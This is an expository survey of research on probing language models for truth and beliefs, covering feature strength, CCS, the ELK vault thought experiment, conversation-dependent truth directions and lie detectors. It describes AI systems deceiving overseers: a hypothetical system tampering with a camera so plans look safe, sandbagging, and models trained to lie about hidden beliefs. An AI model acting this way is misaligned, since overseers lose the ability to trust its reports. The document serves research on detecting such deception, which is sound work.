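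Researchers have proposed "feature strength" as a way to predict which feature a classifier will learn when either of two would be enough. They took 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English and code or prose, and wrote passages that combined these features in pairs. For example, a classifier might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose, which it can do using either feature alone. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict opposite labels.

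They measured the result as the average log-odds in favour of the answer that feature A gives, and found that it was roughly the difference between two numbers:

log-odds for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Each feature has a strength *s* that works like a chess rating, in that the difference between two strengths gives the odds that one feature wins over the other. If language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, the classifier would favour language by log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1. On Qwen3-1.7B, when a pair of features was left out of the fit, the fitted strengths correctly predicted which of the two would win in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned classifiers.

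For probes, a feature's strength in contests with other features closely tracked how far it moved the average activation. Labelled probes thus favour salient features much as unsupervised searches do when the labels fit more than one feature. The researchers measured the shift in activations separately from the contests, so this is also a non-circular test of the claim that prominent features win.

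Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features at every layer. Neither making the lies more blatant nor naming the intended feature in the prompt had much effect on the probes, although naming it usually helped fine-tuned classifiers. AI agents ran most of these experiments. The researchers thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

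The best way to check for such a confound is to add the combinations missing from the data. In the sandbagging example, researchers could use the same pipeline to generate texts in which the model does its best. A probe that detects the pipeline would flag these texts too. Naturally occurring sandbagging would be a more direct test, but researchers may have no examples of it.

### When no correct labels exist

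These checks become much harder when nobody has correct labels for the real task. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method could do well on every benchmark and still fail on this task, with nobody realizing until it caused serious harm. They recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended application, such as salient distractors and very few positive examples. They warn that even these tests can miss problems that arise only in real use.

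Some checks don't require correct labels. A researcher can reverse Alice's opinion in every prompt and run the probe again. This doesn't change the truth, so a truth probe should give the same answers, while a probe that tracks Alice's opinion will reverse all of them. The same test works for other details that shouldn't matter, such as a name or the order of the options. It can only expose distractors that someone has thought of, so a probe that passes may still be tracking something other than truth.

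A researcher can also compare the probe's answers with labels for a suspected distractor. If the two agree on every question, the probe's answers give no information beyond those labels, whichever feature it reads. Partial agreement is harder to interpret because the researcher doesn't know how often the distractor agrees with the truth on the real task.

Events or expensive investigations may eventually reveal some of the answers. If a probe gets 24 of 30 randomly chosen questions right, with its sign fixed in advance, luck is an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would do at least as well less than once in a thousand attempts. But a distractor that has a correlation of 0.6 with the correct answers would also be expected to get 24 right. This is another reason to investigate questions on which the probe and the distractor disagree.

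Researchers can also mix questions with known answers into the real data and score the probe on those. The score indicates how well the probe does on the other questions only if the known ones resemble them in subject, format and difficulty. Otherwise the probe may treat the two groups differently, as when CCS largely separated maths problems from political opinions.

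## Can a model's own knowledge be told from the beliefs of others it represents?

A person's beliefs are harder to exclude from a search than an unrelated word, because they follow much the same logic as the truth. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia also rejects the statement that it isn't. If a network represents what this person believes, a probe for those beliefs can be as consistent as a probe for truth. Stricter consistency rules might expose a probe that tracks the words "Banana" and "Shed", but not one that tracks this person's beliefs.

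Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, support this point with an identity from probability theory. For any statement *x* and any property B, such as "*x* is commonly believed",

Pr(*x* and B) + Pr(not *x*, or not B) = 1

They conclude that coherence alone cannot separate truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed". The identity is correct, but it doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies the same probe to both texts of a pair. If *x* is true and most people reject it, neither *x* nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would output 0 for both, giving a consistency loss of 1. A probe for "most people believe it" would pass the consistency test wherever most people hold a view.

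Adding rules for "and" would exclude some majority beliefs too. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. A majority believes A and a majority believes B, but only one person believes "A and B". The beliefs of a single consistent person would still satisfy the rules.

### Reporting the facts or simulating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem with an imaginary vault that an AI system protects. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, so the developers would like to train a "reporter"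 that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it.

The developers can train the reporter on situations that people understand. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

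| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Both reporters have the same loss in training and differ only where the developers most need an answer. But if the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues reject this training method because it could produce the human simulator, though they don't predict that it would. ARC, the research organisation behind the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

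Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar problem for labelled probes. Researchers can reliably label only clear, uncontroversial statements, and among these, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners. CCS uses no labels, so a human simulator loses the advantage of reproducing them. But its answers can be just as consistent as a direct translator's, so the CCS loss doesn't favour either.

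### How many truth-like features are there?

In 2022, Burns accepted that a search might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes, but expected few such alternatives. His reasoning was that it is often useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but seldom useful to represent what Bill Gates would think unless the prompt asks. If so, a researcher could list the candidates by repeating the search and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

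Choosing among *k* candidates takes log₂ *k* yes-no answers, so two candidates take one answer, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten. Burns expected to need between one and three answers, and thought the problem would be much the same even if it took ten.

Burns also suggested how to get these answers without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a probe for human opinion should give about 50%, while a probe for the beliefs of a more capable model should be confident. This test would fail in the vault example, where a person who sees the diamond on the screen is confident but wrong. CCS may also hide the difference in confidence. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 to a pair can lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however uncertain the model actually is. In this example, the original confidence loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001.

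Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model represents only a few sets of beliefs. Training on internet text rewards a model for representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and a model can represent many features. They expect methods with additional consistency requirements to find these beliefs too.

The number of features may matter less than this exchange suggests. Twenty yes–no answers can distinguish a million candidates if the candidates disagree on questions with known answers. A candidate is harder to rule out when it agrees with the model's own view on every question anyone can check. Farquhar's team gave the example of a simulated agent that is almost identical to the model but wrong about the point at issue. A capable model might well represent such an agent, because it is useful to consider what would follow if its own view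 were mistaken.

Repeating the search under many prompts would test both positions. If Burns is right, the search should keep finding mostly the same few features, whereas if the reply is right, it should find new ones as the prompts bring in new people. Burns suspected that existing models represent roughly what a human would say and that only later ones would have a separate feature for their own view, so testing existing models can provide only part of the answer. The critics said they would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether a search has recovered the model's own knowledge.

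*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on stories in which a character holds a false belief. In Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, linear probes could separately decode what the character believed and what was true in the story. Steering along the probes' directions changed how the models did on tasks about other people's beliefs, so the models appear to use these representations. The book also reports that representations of what is true are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter.

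Stability might therefore help to identify a model's own view. But these probes used labels, and the story supplies the facts that an all-knowing reader would have. The experiment shows that a model can represent two points of view separately, but it doesn't show that either is the model's own.

### What changes when the instructions change

In Farquhar and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, the searches on Chinchilla did better when the prompt included instructions to answer literally. The wording of those instructions came from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so a researcher might plausibly have used it without trying to influence the search. On the other models, the differences between prompts were less systematic.

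*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the test with the same three kinds of prompt on Mistral-7B. It used CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions, and trained a labelled probe for each prompt:

| Accuracy | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 66% | 79% | 79% |
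| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The labelled probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, so information about the correct answers was as linearly readable from the activations with the plain prompt as with the others. The instructions apparently made that information more prominent, and PCA then recovered nearly all of it.

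According to the paper, there was no distractor to remove, and the prompt changed the quality of the knowledge itself, as if the model were simulating a more careful speaker. The labelled probe's accuracy stayed constant, but this doesn't rule out the paper's explanation, because the probe may have used a different direction for each prompt. However, once the prompt contained the instructions, including the professor made no difference to PCA. The experiment therefore shows that a search depends on its prompt, but not that the search switched from one character's beliefs to another's.

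### Truth directions that depend on context

Even a truth direction found using labels can change with the surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes to judge answers to school science questions, then placed relevant facts before the answers. For example, the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere is evidence against the answer that its shortest days are in June.

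A probe on Llama-2-7b gave answers an average probability of 50% when they appeared alone, 78% after facts that supported them, and 24% after facts that contradicted them. The probe had seen no such facts in training. Evidence should change a judgement, but replacing the facts with random characters or unrelated facts moved the output about as far, on average, as the relevant facts did. Training the probe on examples that included the facts roughly halved this error.

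Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the preceding facts, so no layer showed what the model would conclude without them. They also found that a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions was more likely than the original, in its later layers, to treat earlier statements as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment.

A conversation can reverse a truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labels to find a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. When they added an "opposite day" announcement and a few examples of reversed answers to the prompt, false answers moved to the "factual" side. The direction might have tracked the expected answer instead of the true one, so they included opposite-day examples in the training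 data and found a new direction that stayed correct in both settings.

They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new direction still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

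Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations the model appeared to have taken part in. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and its underlying knowledge need not have changed. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be more prone to it. CCS usually did better than chance when there was no conversation, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions about that conversation's topic. It sometimes also failed on the general questions, which the labelled direction had handled well.

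These findings support Farquhar and colleagues' side of the argument, because a direction that seems to represent the model's own view in short prompts can represent a character's view later in a conversation. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, and they read the activations at the answer itself, where a role may have more influence than earlier in the computation. Mallen and Belrose's results with quirky models support the other side. Probes trained on labelled data could often read the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model was about to give the wrong one.

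### Is there one belief to find?

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, so whether it does so is a question for experiments. But they also deny that an accurate probe is enough to establish a belief. Suppose an uncle's stock tips are nearly always wrong. Someone who reverses them will make good forecasts, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own. Similarly, a probe might extract correct answers from information that the model uses differently or not at all.

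Schouten and colleagues adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Their experiments provide some evidence that the model uses such a pattern. In Llama-2-13b, shifting the activation of a stated fact away from "true" lowered the probability the probe assigned to answers that followed from that fact, by up to about ten percentage points.

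However, defining a model's beliefs by what it uses to answer doesn't single out one set. In the chakra conversation, the model's answers follow the role it is playing, so under this definition the role's view is what the model believes at that moment, but it isn't if a belief has to stay the same across conversations. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* treats it as an open question how a state such as a belief relates to the variables in a model's computation. A single variable might correspond to the belief, but it doesn't have to.

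Training can also change what counts as the model's own view. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which fine-tuning implanted beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle. On this evidence, a model's own beliefs may differ from adopted ones only in degree.

Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid the philosophical question by seeking access to whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful. This works well for a model that predicts video of the vault, because the video depends on what happened to the diamond and the camera. It works less well for a model trained on text, because the text depends on what its writers believed. To predict what a mistaken writer will say, the model must represent the mistake, so representations of false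 beliefs contribute to successful predictions as well as representations of true ones.

One way to test this is to train models whose beliefs are known to differ from what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and confirmed their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning and testing them on other tasks. Among 31 models that were prompted rather than trained to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector based on the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the checks used to confirm the models' beliefs had favoured models that revealed them in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.
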